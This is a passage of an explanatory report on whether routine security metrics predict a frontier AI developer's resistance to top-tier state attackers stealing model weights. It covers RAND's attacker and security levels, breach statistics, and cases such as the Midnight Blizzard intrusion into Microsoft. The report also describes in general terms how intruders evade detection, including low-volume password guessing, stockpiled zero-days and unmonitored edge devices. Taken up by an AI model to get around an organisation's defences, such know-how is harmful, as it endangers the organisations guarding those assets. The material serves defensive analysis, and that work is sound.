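# Whether routine security metrics reveal resistance to top-tier state attackers

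## What do security teams measure, and what is a top-tier state attacker?

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model. Training sets them by processing enormous amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips, and anyone with a copy can then run the model. Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep those models' weights secret and employ security teams to guard them. These teams track their work with routine security metrics, which are figures they collect continuously in normal operation, such as how fast they install software fixes or how many break-ins they know of.

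Most of that practice developed in response to criminals. Model weights also attract the intelligence services of powerful states, which have far more money and patience than a criminal gang. Victims rarely detect these services during an attack. It is an open question how much the usual figures reveal about a company's chances against them.

### Why a state would want model weights

Stealing a model's weights is appealing largely because running a stolen model costs far less than developing one, as *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains. The report is by RAND, an American nonprofit that researches public policy. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two of the leading models at the time, not including data and research. A thief avoids these expenses but still needs computing power to run the model, at a cost RAND put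 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of a word). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to work it out from the weights themselves.

Once weights are stolen, the developer also cannot recall them or control who uses the model or for what. Thiergart pointed out in *Security* (2025), a conference talk, that a thief can remove the model's safety training. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

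Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect the motive to grow. Their main concern is a company close to automating AI research. They argue that at that stage, a model's value comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company and less from sales to customers. A rival state then has strong reasons to acquire the model or stop others from having it.

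The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which helps the defender because copying them out of a building or across a network takes time and may attract notice. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research ideas, contrasts weights, which can stay on a small number of guarded servers, with ideas, which someone can reveal in a short conversation.

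### Routine metrics, risk indicators and thresholds

A security team's regular report to management usually contains some or all of these figures:

- Patching time: the days between the release of a fix for a software flaw and its installation on the company's machines.
- Phishing test failures: the share of staff who click the link or type in a password when the security team sends them a fake malicious email.
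- Strong login coverage: the share of accounts that demand a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a hardware key.
- Alerts blocked: the number of malicious emails, files and connections that security software stopped in a given month.
- Time to detect: the average time between an intruder's entry and its discovery, over the intrusions that the team discovered.
- External security rating: a score that an outside firm computes from what it can see over the internet, such as outdated software on public servers.
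- Audit certificates: the recognised standards that an outside auditor has confirmed the company meets.
- Known incidents: the number of successful intrusions that the company knows of in a given period.

Patching time and login coverage describe the company's own machines and accounts, so a team can check both directly. Blocked alerts, time to detect and known incidents also depend on what attackers do, and they exclude any intrusion that nobody noticed.

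Governments collect such figures too. The US Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires the head of each federal agency to report on how adequate and effective its information security is. Agencies use the official set of metrics in *FY 2025 CIO FISMA Metrics* (2024), from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). FISMA also requires protection in proportion to the risk and to the harm a breach would do, so each agency needs a way to assess its risk from its figures.

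A key risk indicator (KRI) is meant to make that step. It is a measurement that a team reports to management because a change in it should signal a change in risk. Suppose a company tracks the share of its laptops that still lack a critical fix two weeks after its release. If the share rises from 2% to 9%, more laptops are exposed to anyone who knows the flaw, and management has a reason to act before a break-in happens.

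An escalation threshold is a value or event, fixed in advance, at which a matter must go to a higher decision-maker or a set response must begin. The same company might rule that once more than 5% of laptops are unpatched, the head of security must tell the chief executive within a day. People set the threshold beforehand because, once a problem arises, someone can usually find a reason to delay.

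The definition of a KRI says what the metric should do, but whether a given number is a good indicator depends on the attacker. The laptop figure is a fair guide to the danger from an attacker who tries well-known flaws on everybody. It doesn't measure the danger from a zero-day, a flaw that an attacker exploits before the software's maker has a fix for it, because there is nothing yet to install. Judging a metric therefore requires a careful description of the attackers.

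### Five classes of attacker

Most of this field now describes top-tier state attackers using RAND's 2024 study, which sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money that go into a single operation.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
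| OC2, professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but real access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading state services | 100, including spies and break-in specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
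| OC5, top-priority operations by the top services | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The categories describe operations, so one country can appear in two rows. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations to which the most capable states give the highest priority. For the security of model weights, a top-tier state attacker is one of those most capable states running an OC5 operation.

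From OC4 to OC5, the staff grows tenfold, the budget a hundredfold, and the labour from about 100 person-years to several thousand. The billion-dollar budget understates the resources of such a service, which has already paid for much of its toolkit. RAND makes this point about estimates such as "this flaw costs $500,000 to buy", because a state that stockpiles such flaws and reuses them across many operations pays much less for each extra attack.

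### Five levels of security

RAND matched each numbered class of attacker with a security level of the same number. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateurs, and one at SL3 can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders. A system at SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state services. The wording is weaker for SL5, which describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations.

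RAND's benchmark for each level is a cumulative list of the minimum measures experts would expect to find there. SL1 includes multifactor login, software updates and basic staff training. At SL2, the weights are stored only on servers, not laptops, and outsiders test the defences. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme and restricts authorised staff to a narrow software interface that makes copying the weights hard. From SL4 on, defenders stop relying on ordinary software at the critical points and build limits into hardware, including a cap on how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. At SL5, all weights except those in use for customers are kept on a completely isolated network. The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

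Several of the routine metrics correspond to the lower of RAND's security levels. Multifactor login appears at SL1, which RAND considered insufficient against all but the most trivial attackers. Software updates should be moderately frequent at SL1, frequent at SL2 and very frequent at SL3. RAND's overview doesn't require faster updates above SL3, and the corresponding entry at SL4 is about limiting how much software is exposed to attack. A company could therefore have the best patching record in its industry and still lack most of what separates SL3 from SL5.

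RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

### Where the levels come from

The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND's researchers listed 38 attack vectors, distinct techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. They range from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-in. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and with their help scored every vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and a 5 means more than 80%.

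RAND's scores apply to attacks on a hypothetical average technology company with SL1 protection. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief a useful step closer to the goal, even if several more steps remain. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so each score is a rough midpoint of expert opinion, not a calculated average.

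The researchers then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on the technique it counters. Attacks on software for which a patch exists score 3 even for amateurs, so updates start at SL1. Side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from traces such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions, score 1 for attackers up to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so defences against them start at SL4. The researchers adjusted the resulting lists in further rounds with the experts.

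RAND found real cases of the vast majority of the attack techniques, but it had no record of outcomes. No one has run thousand-person operations against a sample of SL4 companies to measure how many keep their weights. Detected attacks would be a poor substitute, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

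The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 but agreed much less on those for SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A company's claim to have reached SL2 therefore has a much clearer meaning than a claim to have reached SL4. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions of attackers and levels unchanged. They also relied mainly on expert opinion, gathered in a 20-person workshop and follow-up interviews.

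### The SL5 standard

RAND offered its benchmarks as a rough guide, not a standard. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that Thiergart leads with Phil Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, has set out to write a standard for the top level, SL5. The institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the goal as cyber, physical, insider and supply chain security that can withstand the most capable states. The group wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3 in May 2025.

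Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their draft in March 2026. They adopt RAND's OC5 as the adversary, with the same thousand people and billion dollars, and write their requirements as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The draft covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. It places systems that handle the weights in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, on a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to keep the weights from leaving even if the other defences fail. The draft leaves some of the hardest questions open, including whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help.

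The draft also contains a working example of indicators tied to escalation. It requires an insider-threat programme in which warning signs about a person lead to protective steps, including suspending that person's access. A company can run such a programme because it can watch its own employees, but it can't observe a foreign intelligence service in the same way.

### Resistance

Ideally, a security team would report resistance, R(A, b, t), which is the probability that attacker A, with budget b and time t, fails to get the weights. More money or time can lower R but cannot raise it, because an attacker with more of either can still do everything they could do with less.

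RAND's scores show how much an attack's chance of success depends on the attacker, even when the company and its defences stay the same. For an attempt to plant a spy among the average technology company's job applicants, the chance of success is at most 20% for a crime syndicate, 40 to 60% for a standard state operation, and more than 80% for a top-priority state operation. These figures cover only one step in a theft.

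The period an attacker has matters just as much, as the bandwidth limit shows. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabit per second. A thief who controlled the whole connection would need about 185 days to get everything out. That limit alone comes close to full protection against someone who has a month. An OC5 operation has years, so the limit works against it only if somebody notices the leak within those six months or the company replaces the model before the copy is complete.

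Repeated attempts also make a breach more likely. If a company has a 90% chance of resisting each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of resisting ten in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures, so the true figure could well be lower.

"Our weights are secure" has no definite meaning until the speaker says against whom, with what budget and for how long. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly use their framework to ask which protection a particular asset would need against a particular class of adversary.

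A board that wants to know R for an OC5 operation instead receives patching times, phishing results and incident counts. Good scores may well go with fewer ordinary break-ins, but the board has to decide whether they also indicate resistance to an OC5 attacker. It also has to decide whether years without a known theft count in the company's favour, since a successful thief might have left no trace. And it needs a rule for when to escalate, even though the attacker it fears most may never cause a visible incident.

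## What do routine metrics predict about ordinary breaches?

Some routine metrics predict break-ins. Academics and insurers have both found that companies that patch quickly and expose little software to the internet tend to suffer fewer incidents than comparable companies that don't. They found this by comparing the metrics with lists of known incidents, most of which are the work of criminals.

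### Whose attacks fill the data

The best-known collection of breach statistics is the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual survey by the American telecoms company Verizon. It covers more than 31,000 security incidents from about a year ending in autumn 2025, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches at organisations in 145 countries. The cases are not a random sample, because they come from the work of almost a hundred contributors, including incident response firms, police forces and cyber insurers. The contributors anonymise their cases, and Verizon converts them to a common format. A case counts as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party, so the collection can't include thefts that nobody noticed.

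Money was a motive in 88% of these breaches and espionage in 13%, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a security company's summary. (Some breaches have more than one motive.) Among outside attackers, organised crime made up 87% and state-affiliated groups 15%. The mix varies a great deal by sector:

| Sector | Confirmed breaches | Financial motive | Espionage motive |
|---|---|---|---|
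| Utilities | 597 | 36% | 71% |
| Public administration | 2,410 | 69% | 33% |
| Information | 1,099 | 84% | 16% |
| Manufacturing | 2,713 | 87% | 15% |
| Professional services | 2,558 | 96% | 5% |
| Finance and insurance | 1,300 | 98% | 3% |
| Healthcare | 1,438 | 99% | 2% |

An AI developer would probably fall under information, which includes software publishers, or professional services, which includes research laboratories.

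These shares depend on who contributes cases as well as on what attackers do. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the espionage share in manufacturing rose from 3% to 20% between the 2024 and 2025 editions. It then fell to 15%. The rise may reflect more spying on manufacturers, but Verizon warns that reporting rules, outside scrutiny and the number of available cases all affect how an industry appears in the data. The state-linked share also varies by region. Computer Weekly puts it at 23% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and 14% in the rest of the world.

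Mandiant, an incident response firm owned by Google, publishes the other widely read annual survey. Kutscher (2026) says the latest edition, *M-Trends 2026*, draws on over 500,000 hours of the firm's own investigations. Companies typically enter this sample by hiring Mandiant, which they have little reason to do until someone suspects an intrusion. Financially motivated groups made up 41% of the "threat clusters" that Mandiant observed in 2025, down from 55% in 2024. A threat cluster is activity that analysts attribute to the same intruder, so a gang that robs 300 companies can count once. Criminals therefore make up a smaller share here than in Verizon's count of breaches, and the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

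Routine metrics probably matter for the attacks in these collections. In Verizon's data, 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a software flaw, 16% with phishing and 13% with stolen or guessed credentials. Patching time, phishing test results and strong login coverage each measure a defence against one of these. Many organisations could also improve their patching considerably. They fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those known to be under attack, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days.

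### Forecasting incidents from outside

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tried to forecast incidents using only what an outsider can see of an organisation's network. They collected 258 features for each organisation. Five measured misconfiguration, such as the share of the network's web certificates that browsers don't trust. Another 180 were daily counts, over 60 days, of the network's addresses on public blacklists for spam, phishing and scanning. A further 72 summarised how high those counts went, how long they stayed there and how often they returned. The last feature was the network's size. A random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, turned the features into a risk score between 0 and 1.

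The researchers measured outcomes using a little over 1,000 incident reports from three public databases, covering August 2013 to December 2014. They trained the program on the earlier incidents and tested it on the later ones. At one setting, it flagged 90% of the networks that later had a reported incident and 10% of those that did not.

This is a strong result for ranking networks by risk, but it doesn't mean a flagged network will probably suffer a breach. The researchers divided the internet into about 2.9 million networks. A 10% false alarm rate would produce about 290,000 false alarms, compared with about 900 correct warnings if 1,000 networks had reported incidents. Only about three in every thousand flagged networks would then have a reported incident, though others surely had incidents they never reported.

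The features seem to work mainly as signs of poor maintenance. An untrusted certificate rarely lets anyone in, but it suggests that nobody is looking after the servers. Liu and colleagues found that how long and how often a network showed malicious activity carried about twice as much weight in the forecast as how severe the activity was. They took duration and frequency as signs of how quickly the network's staff clean up. The most important single misconfiguration was the share of untrusted certificates. They suggest this is because most of the incidents in their data were attacks on websites, and bad certificates go with badly run websites. With a different set of incidents, a different metric could have been the most important.

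This outcome data includes hardly any state espionage. Of the 937 incidents in the paper's breakdown, 368 were attacks on web applications, 113 were defaced websites and only 16 were cyber espionage. The researchers also left out physical theft and deliberate misuse by insiders, although RAND counts break-ins and bribery among the ways to steal model weights. They state that their method isn't aimed at highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives, and give the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures as an example. The program did score Sony above the alarm threshold, but it also did so for about a tenth of the networks with no reported incident, so the Sony result is weak evidence that it can predict such attacks.

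Liu and colleagues also relabelled random victims as non-victims to test whether missing reports would spoil the forecast. It made no difference, because a hundred mislabelled victims among millions of networks almost never ended up in the training sample. That is reassuring about random gaps, but the gaps in espionage cases are not random. They note that incidents mostly become public when outsiders can see them, as with a defaced website, or when a company has to disclose the loss of customers' data. A secret copy of model weights meets neither condition, and a program can't learn to predict a kind of attack that is missing from its examples.

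### Ratings, questionnaires and audits

Several companies now sell security ratings built on similar outside measurements, and insurers can check those ratings against their customers' claims. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviews seven academic and eleven industry studies on which protective measures are associated with better outcomes. It ranks managing the attack surface, meaning the software and services an attacker can reach, as the most effective measure and fast patching as the second.

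The rating firm BitSight and the insurance broker Marsh compared ratings with claims from November 2018 to June 2021. BitSight's overall score was the best predictor of a claim, followed by patching speed. Patching also ranked second in Marsh's study with SecurityScorecard, a competing rating firm. The insurer Coalition found that customers with even one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to file a claim.

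Insurers' questionnaires cover measures that an outside scan can't detect. In Marsh's 2023 study of the answers, hardening (switching off unneeded functions and tightening settings) had the strongest association with fewer claims, at a factor of 5.58. Staff training scored 1.76, and multifactor login scored 1.44, the lowest of the eleven measures tested.

The result for multifactor login is odd, because Microsoft found that it cut the risk of compromise for individual accounts by 99%. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* offers two possible explanations. Companies may roll the measure out unevenly, so that intruders find the accounts without it. Marsh's clients may also be large firms that face more capable attackers. A study of Google accounts gives some support to the idea that the measure's success depends on the attacker. Confirming a login on a separate device stopped 94% of phishing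 attacks but only 76% of targeted ones, so the share that got through was four times as high. Even those targeted attacks presumably fell far short of a thousand-person state operation.

An incident appears in insurance data only if the customer noticed a tangible loss and filed a claim for it. Ransomware fits this definition because the attackers announce themselves and demand money. A spy who copies files and leaves could appear in the data only if the company found out and then had costs to claim, such as the cost of an investigation.

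Audit results predict breaches less consistently. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) used audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on the internal controls of listed companies. Its models explained from under 1% to 36% of the variation in breaches. They fit common types of breach better because there were more cases to learn from. Rare types of attack provide few cases, so a metric's link to them is hard to estimate even when some are recorded.

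Most of the studies in the 2024 review show only correlations, and the industry ones had no conventional peer review. Researchers also tend to study whatever is easy to scan from outside. The findings on patching and attack surface are still fairly convincing. They recur in separate datasets, they have an obvious technical explanation, and the companies that published them had little to gain from recommending work that any competent IT department can do itself.

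### Why firms with more security sometimes report more incidents

In *SoK*, a 2021 review of research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme find that indicators of security, such as patching speed, explain an important part of the differences in compromise once studies account for threat and exposure, especially when a study combines several indicators. Threat concerns the attackers a firm faces, and exposure concerns how much it has for them to attack. Simple statistics that leave out these factors can produce spurious results in which firms that spend more on security, or that apply updates, have higher rates of compromise. Woods and Böhme therefore propose a causal model that treats security, threat and exposure as underlying factors, which researchers cannot measure directly and have to infer from indicators.

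Differences in exposure can make a helpful security programme look harmful. Suppose 80% of large firms and 20% of small ones suffer an incident each year, and a programme cuts both rates by a quarter, to 60% and 15%. Suppose also that large firms are more likely to buy the programme, so that nine in ten firms with it are large and nine in ten without it are small. The incident rate is then 55.5% among firms with the programme and 26% among those without it, so the programme appears to double the risk even though it lowers the risk for both large and small firms.

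In real data, size can predict security incidents far better than security measures do. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* describes a study of web hosting companies in which the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained another 3%. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025) reports a similar pattern among Canadian businesses. Large firms were 5.7 percentage points more likely to have an incident, while anti-malware software, access controls and other individual measures had no statistically significant effect. These measures may still help, since a yes-or-no question about a tool doesn't measure how well a firm runs it, and firms under heavier attack have more reason to buy it. Attack pressure also had the strongest link to damage in *Cyber Risk Structure*, a study of 2025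 data by the security vendor Trend Micro.

Timing also makes the link between security spending and breaches harder to interpret, because many firms buy security after a breach. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, cites research on American hospitals. One study found that hospitals that invested more in security had more breaches. Another, which looked at the timing of investment, found that hospitals that invested before any breach were less likely to have one later.

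Gandal and colleagues addressed the problem using a compulsory government survey of Israeli firms from 2020 and 2021. Firms reported which of 20 precautions they used and whether they had had to handle a cyberattack in the past 12 months. Those with more precautions reported more attacks. The researchers then used a government security guide from June 2017. Firms that had fully implemented it had probably taken their precautions well before the reported attacks, so a comparison based on the guide should not be affected by purchases made in response to those attacks.

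Among the 993 firms that knew of the guide, those that had fully implemented it used 15.8 precautions on average, and 42% of them had an incident. The rest used 14.7 on average, and 49% had one. After adjusting for size, industry and other signs of an attractive target, the researchers estimated that, for large firms that use cloud services, going from 13 precautions to 18 lowers the chance of an incident from 81% to 58%.

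The estimate depends on the debatable assumption that implementing the guide reduced incidents only through the precautions on the list. The researchers interpret full implementation as a sign of a vigilant firm, and vigilance probably helps in ways that a 20-item list doesn't capture. Their definition of an incident is also broad enough to include failed attempts that the security team dealt with, and only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm. An espionage operation that nobody noticed would not be counted.

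Detection can bias incident counts in the same direction as exposure. Suppose a company suffers ten intrusions a year and notices three. It hires better analysts, who cut the intrusions to six and notice five of them. Intrusions have fallen by 40%, but known incidents have risen from three to five. This effect may distort the Israeli survey, since a firm with nobody watching its network will find few attacks to handle.

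Frontier AI developers are attractive targets and employ security teams, so both effects apply to them. Comparing a developer's incident count with an ordinary software company's would therefore not show which has better defences. The number of blocked attacks is also hard to interpret without knowing how many were attempted. Aspen Digital, a policy programme that has proposed national security metrics, says the percentage of malicious activity prevented would be a great metric if anyone knew the total.

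### What a metric is calibrated against

Calibrating a security metric means checking it against recorded incidents. If 20 out of 1,000 companies with a certain rating have a recorded breach within a year, that rating corresponds to a 2% annual risk of the kinds of breach that get recorded.

In *Threat-Based Risk Assessment for Enterprise Networks*, Lippmann and Riordan similarly object that common security counts, such as the number of files scanned or of severe flaws, are hard to interpret because nobody knows how they relate to the risk from modern threats. Their own metrics, developed at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, each estimate the risk from one threat. The metric for software flaws covers only attackers who exploit known flaws, so a company that patched all of those immediately could in principle reduce its estimated risk to zero but would still be vulnerable to zero-days.

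Outcome data usually mix different attackers together. For companies with score *s*, the expected number of recorded incidents is

I(s) = Σₖ aₖ × (1 − Rₖ(s)) × dₖ

where *aₖ* is the number of attempts by attackers of kind *k*, *Rₖ(s)* is the companies' resistance to them, and *dₖ* is the chance that a successful attack enters the data. The formula adds up the results for every kind of attacker. If a group makes few attempts or its successes rarely come to light, it barely affects the total, however much damage it does.

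Suppose that a group of companies with poor scores and a group with good scores each face 1,000 attacks by criminals and 100 by states. Half of the successful criminal attacks are recorded, but only a tenth of the successful state attacks are. In the group with poor scores, criminals succeed 400 times and states 90 times, which gives 209 recorded incidents. In the group with good scores, criminals succeed only 100 times. If good scores make no difference against states, which again succeed 90 times, this group has 59 recorded incidents. If states succeed only 10 times, it has 51.

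A researcher would therefore find that good scores go with 72% fewer incidents if the metric is worthless against states, and 76% fewer if it is excellent. Incident counts of this size easily vary by seven or eight through chance alone, so the researcher could not tell which case was true. Either result would support the conclusion that the metric works.

Sorting the incidents by motive could help show whether companies with good scores suffer less of the espionage that victims discover. If the 13% espionage share holds for all of Verizon's breaches, there are nearly 3,000 espionage cases to study, far more than the 16 that Liu and colleagues had. But the label "espionage" doesn't indicate how many people or how much money an operation had, and the collection includes only detected cases. If less capable spies are easier both to stop and to catch, a metric tested on these cases would look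 more useful against top-tier state attackers than it is.

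## How do state operations get in, and which metrics would register them?

State attackers often use the same routes as criminals, such as an unpatched flaw or a weak password. They can also use methods available to few criminals, such as a private stock of zero-days or a spy on the target's staff. The route determines which metrics, if any, would change before or during an attack. Some routes would leave every metric on a company's security dashboard within its target.

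### Known flaws

*Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) has the most useful data on state-linked groups and software flaws. The study draws on more than 500 public reports on "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for organised groups that pursue chosen targets over a long time. Most of these groups have links to a state, but at least one, FIN8, is criminal. Two researchers read each report and noted when a campaign began, how the attackers got in and which flaws they used. The resulting database covers 352 campaigns by 86 groups between 2008 and January 2020.

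In 190 of the campaigns, the reports describe no software flaw. Of the other 162, 119 used only flaws that were already in the US government's public database at the time. The remaining 43, about one in eight of all the campaigns, used at least one flaw before it became public. Targeted phishing emails were far more common and appeared in about 250 campaigns, sometimes together with a flaw.

The researchers then calculated how much it would have helped to update software faster. They took about 70 campaigns that had exploited any of five common products, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Flash Player, and simulated them against imaginary companies with different update habits. They counted a campaign as successful if the company had installed a version with the flaw that the campaign exploited.

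| When the company updates | Updates over 12 years | Campaigns that could succeed | Odds compared with the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as each new version appears | 360 | 22–58% | 1–4.9 times |
| One month after each new version | 357 | 58–64% | 4.9–6.2 times |
| Three months after each new version | 350 | 72–75% | 9.1–10.5 times |
| Seven months after each new version | 337 | 86–88% | 21.7–24.5 times |
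| Only for public flaws, one month late | 44 | 61–67% | 5.5–7.0 times |

The ranges arise because the data give only the month of each event. The lower figure is calculated as if an update always came before an attack in the same month, and the higher figure as if it always came after. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so they grow faster than the probability. A company that waits a month faces at least 4.9 times the odds of the best case, but 2.6 times the probability.

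Patching time therefore measures a weakness that state-linked groups do use. Verizon found a median of 43 days to fix flaws under active attack, which would put a typical organisation between the one-month and three-month rows. The number of updates a company installs is much less informative. The company that installed 44 updates was almost as safe as the one that installed 357, because those 44 fixed the publicly known flaws.

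A follow-up, *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023), concludes that software updates are not the answer for anyone who wants more security. That seems too strong, since the gap between 22% and 72% is large. But few companies can install every update on the day it comes out, and even the ideal company remained vulnerable to more than a fifth of the campaigns.

A bigger limitation is that the calculation assumes each attack would unfold as it did before. A real attacker who finds one flaw patched can try another flaw or another route. The frequent use of known flaws shows that those flaws were enough against many targets, but it is little evidence of what else the attackers had in reserve. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, noted that attackers in 2025 exploited brand-new flaws almost immediately and also kept using flaws that were years old.

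Patching time and the share of unpatched machines would show exposure to a known flaw before an attacker used it. An external security rating might also fall if the outdated software faces the internet. Phishing test results, login coverage and audit certificates could all remain satisfactory. Phishing tests are relevant to the 250 campaigns that used targeted emails, but a test email sent to the whole staff is probably easier to spot than one a spy has written for a single engineer.

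### Passwords and the intrusion into Microsoft's email

An attacker with a working password does not need a software flaw. On 12 January 2024, Microsoft discovered hackers who had been in its corporate systems since late November 2023. Microsoft (2024) attributed the intrusion to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The hackers had copied emails and attachments from senior leaders and staff in the security and legal departments. At first they were looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard.

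The attackers tried common passwords on a limited number of accounts until one worked on an old test account without multifactor login. According to Microsoft, they kept the number of attempts low and sent their traffic through home internet connections, which made it hard to distinguish from ordinary users' traffic. They then used the account to reach an old test application with extensive permissions in the corporate network, and used those permissions to give themselves access to mailboxes.

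Most metrics on a typical security dashboard would have shown no problem during the attack. Microsoft found that the attack did not depend on a flaw in its products, so faster patching would have made no difference. No employee had to click on a malicious link. There were too few failed logins to set off the usual alarms, and the intrusion was missing from the count of known incidents for six or seven weeks. Microsoft identified the attack in its records of mailbox activity, helped by what its analysts already knew about the group.

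Measuring multifactor login coverage could have revealed the weakness beforehand, but only if the count included forgotten test accounts. Even then, a high average can hide the problem. A company with 200,000 accounts and 99.9% coverage has 200 accounts without multifactor login, and an attacker may need only one. Microsoft's policy at the time of the discovery would have required multifactor login on any new account of this kind. The old account predated that protection, so a report on compliance among new accounts would not have included it.

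Microsoft reported in March 2024 that the group had increased some of its activity, such as password guessing, as much as tenfold in February from an already large volume in January. Blocked login attempts, a routine metric, therefore peaked after Microsoft had found and announced the intrusion. The earlier guesses that let the hackers in had been too infrequent to attract attention.

By March, the hackers had also used information from the stolen emails to reach some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems. In January, the company had reported no evidence of access to source code, which may have been true then, since the emails contained secrets that the hackers could try later. The theft of a few mailboxes from an AI developer could likewise be an early step towards stealing its model weights, even if the first investigation finds that the weights are safe.

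The SVR is a leading state service, but a lone professional could have gotten in the same way. The SVR presumably used this method because it took little effort and worked. A simple break-in is therefore weak evidence that the intruder is an ordinary criminal.

### Zero-days

Patching-time metrics don't register zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws before a patch is available. In its yearly count, Google's threat intelligence group found 90 such flaws exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*).

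Google could attribute the first use of 42 of the 90 flaws. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* lists 12 firm attributions to states, 15 to commercial spyware vendors and nine to financially motivated groups. States therefore account for 29% of the attributed flaws, or 13% of all 90. The true share is probably higher, since spyware vendors sell to governments and more than half of the flaws have no known first user. Seven of the 12 state cases involved China. Charrier and colleagues count "at least 10" for China, probably because they include less certain attributions.

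All 90 flaws have been discovered and patched, so the count can't include a zero-day that a state still keeps secret. The totals also grow as old cases come to light. Google later raised its 2024 figure from 75 to 78, according to VPN Central's *Google tracked 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, with enterprise targets rising fast*.

State espionage groups aimed just over half of their attributed zero-day attacks at security appliances and "edge devices", such as the routers and firewalls that connect a company's network to the internet. Most edge devices can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers, so Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 edge-device zero-days is too low. The lack of monitoring also affects a company's own figures, because an intruder on an unmonitored firewall generates few alerts.

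A state can keep a zero-day for years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), examined 207 exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) dating from 2002 to 2016. They came from a private research group, which served as a stand-in for a state's stockpile. On average, 6.9 years passed between the private discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. The Hill's *Government-held security vulnerabilities last for years* gives the likely range as 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

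In a typical year, other people independently found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stock. Suppose a state holds ten zero-days in software that an AI developer uses, and each has a separate 5.7% chance of rediscovery within a year. The chance that outsiders find none of them is 0.943 to the tenth power, or about 56%, and the chance that they find all ten is negligible. A developer could install every patch within an hour all year and still almost certainly be open to at least one of the state's exploits, unless routine software changes happened to remove the flaws.

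Ablon and Bogart warn that their results apply only to similar collections, and their data end in 2016. AI now helps both attackers and software makers find flaws faster, so a secret flaw may have a shorter life and may also be easier to replace.

Before an attack, the best routine indicator of this risk is how much software and equipment the company exposes to the internet, which external ratings partly measure. The less it exposes, the fewer places an attacker can use a zero-day. An attacker who gets in still has to move towards the weights, which could trigger an alert. If it doesn't, the attack may not change any of the usual metrics.

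### Suppliers and the xz backdoor

A company that installs updates quickly will also quickly install a malicious one from a supplier. This nearly happened on a large scale in 2024 with xz Utils, a free set of compression tools that many Linux systems use. One unpaid volunteer had maintained the project for years.

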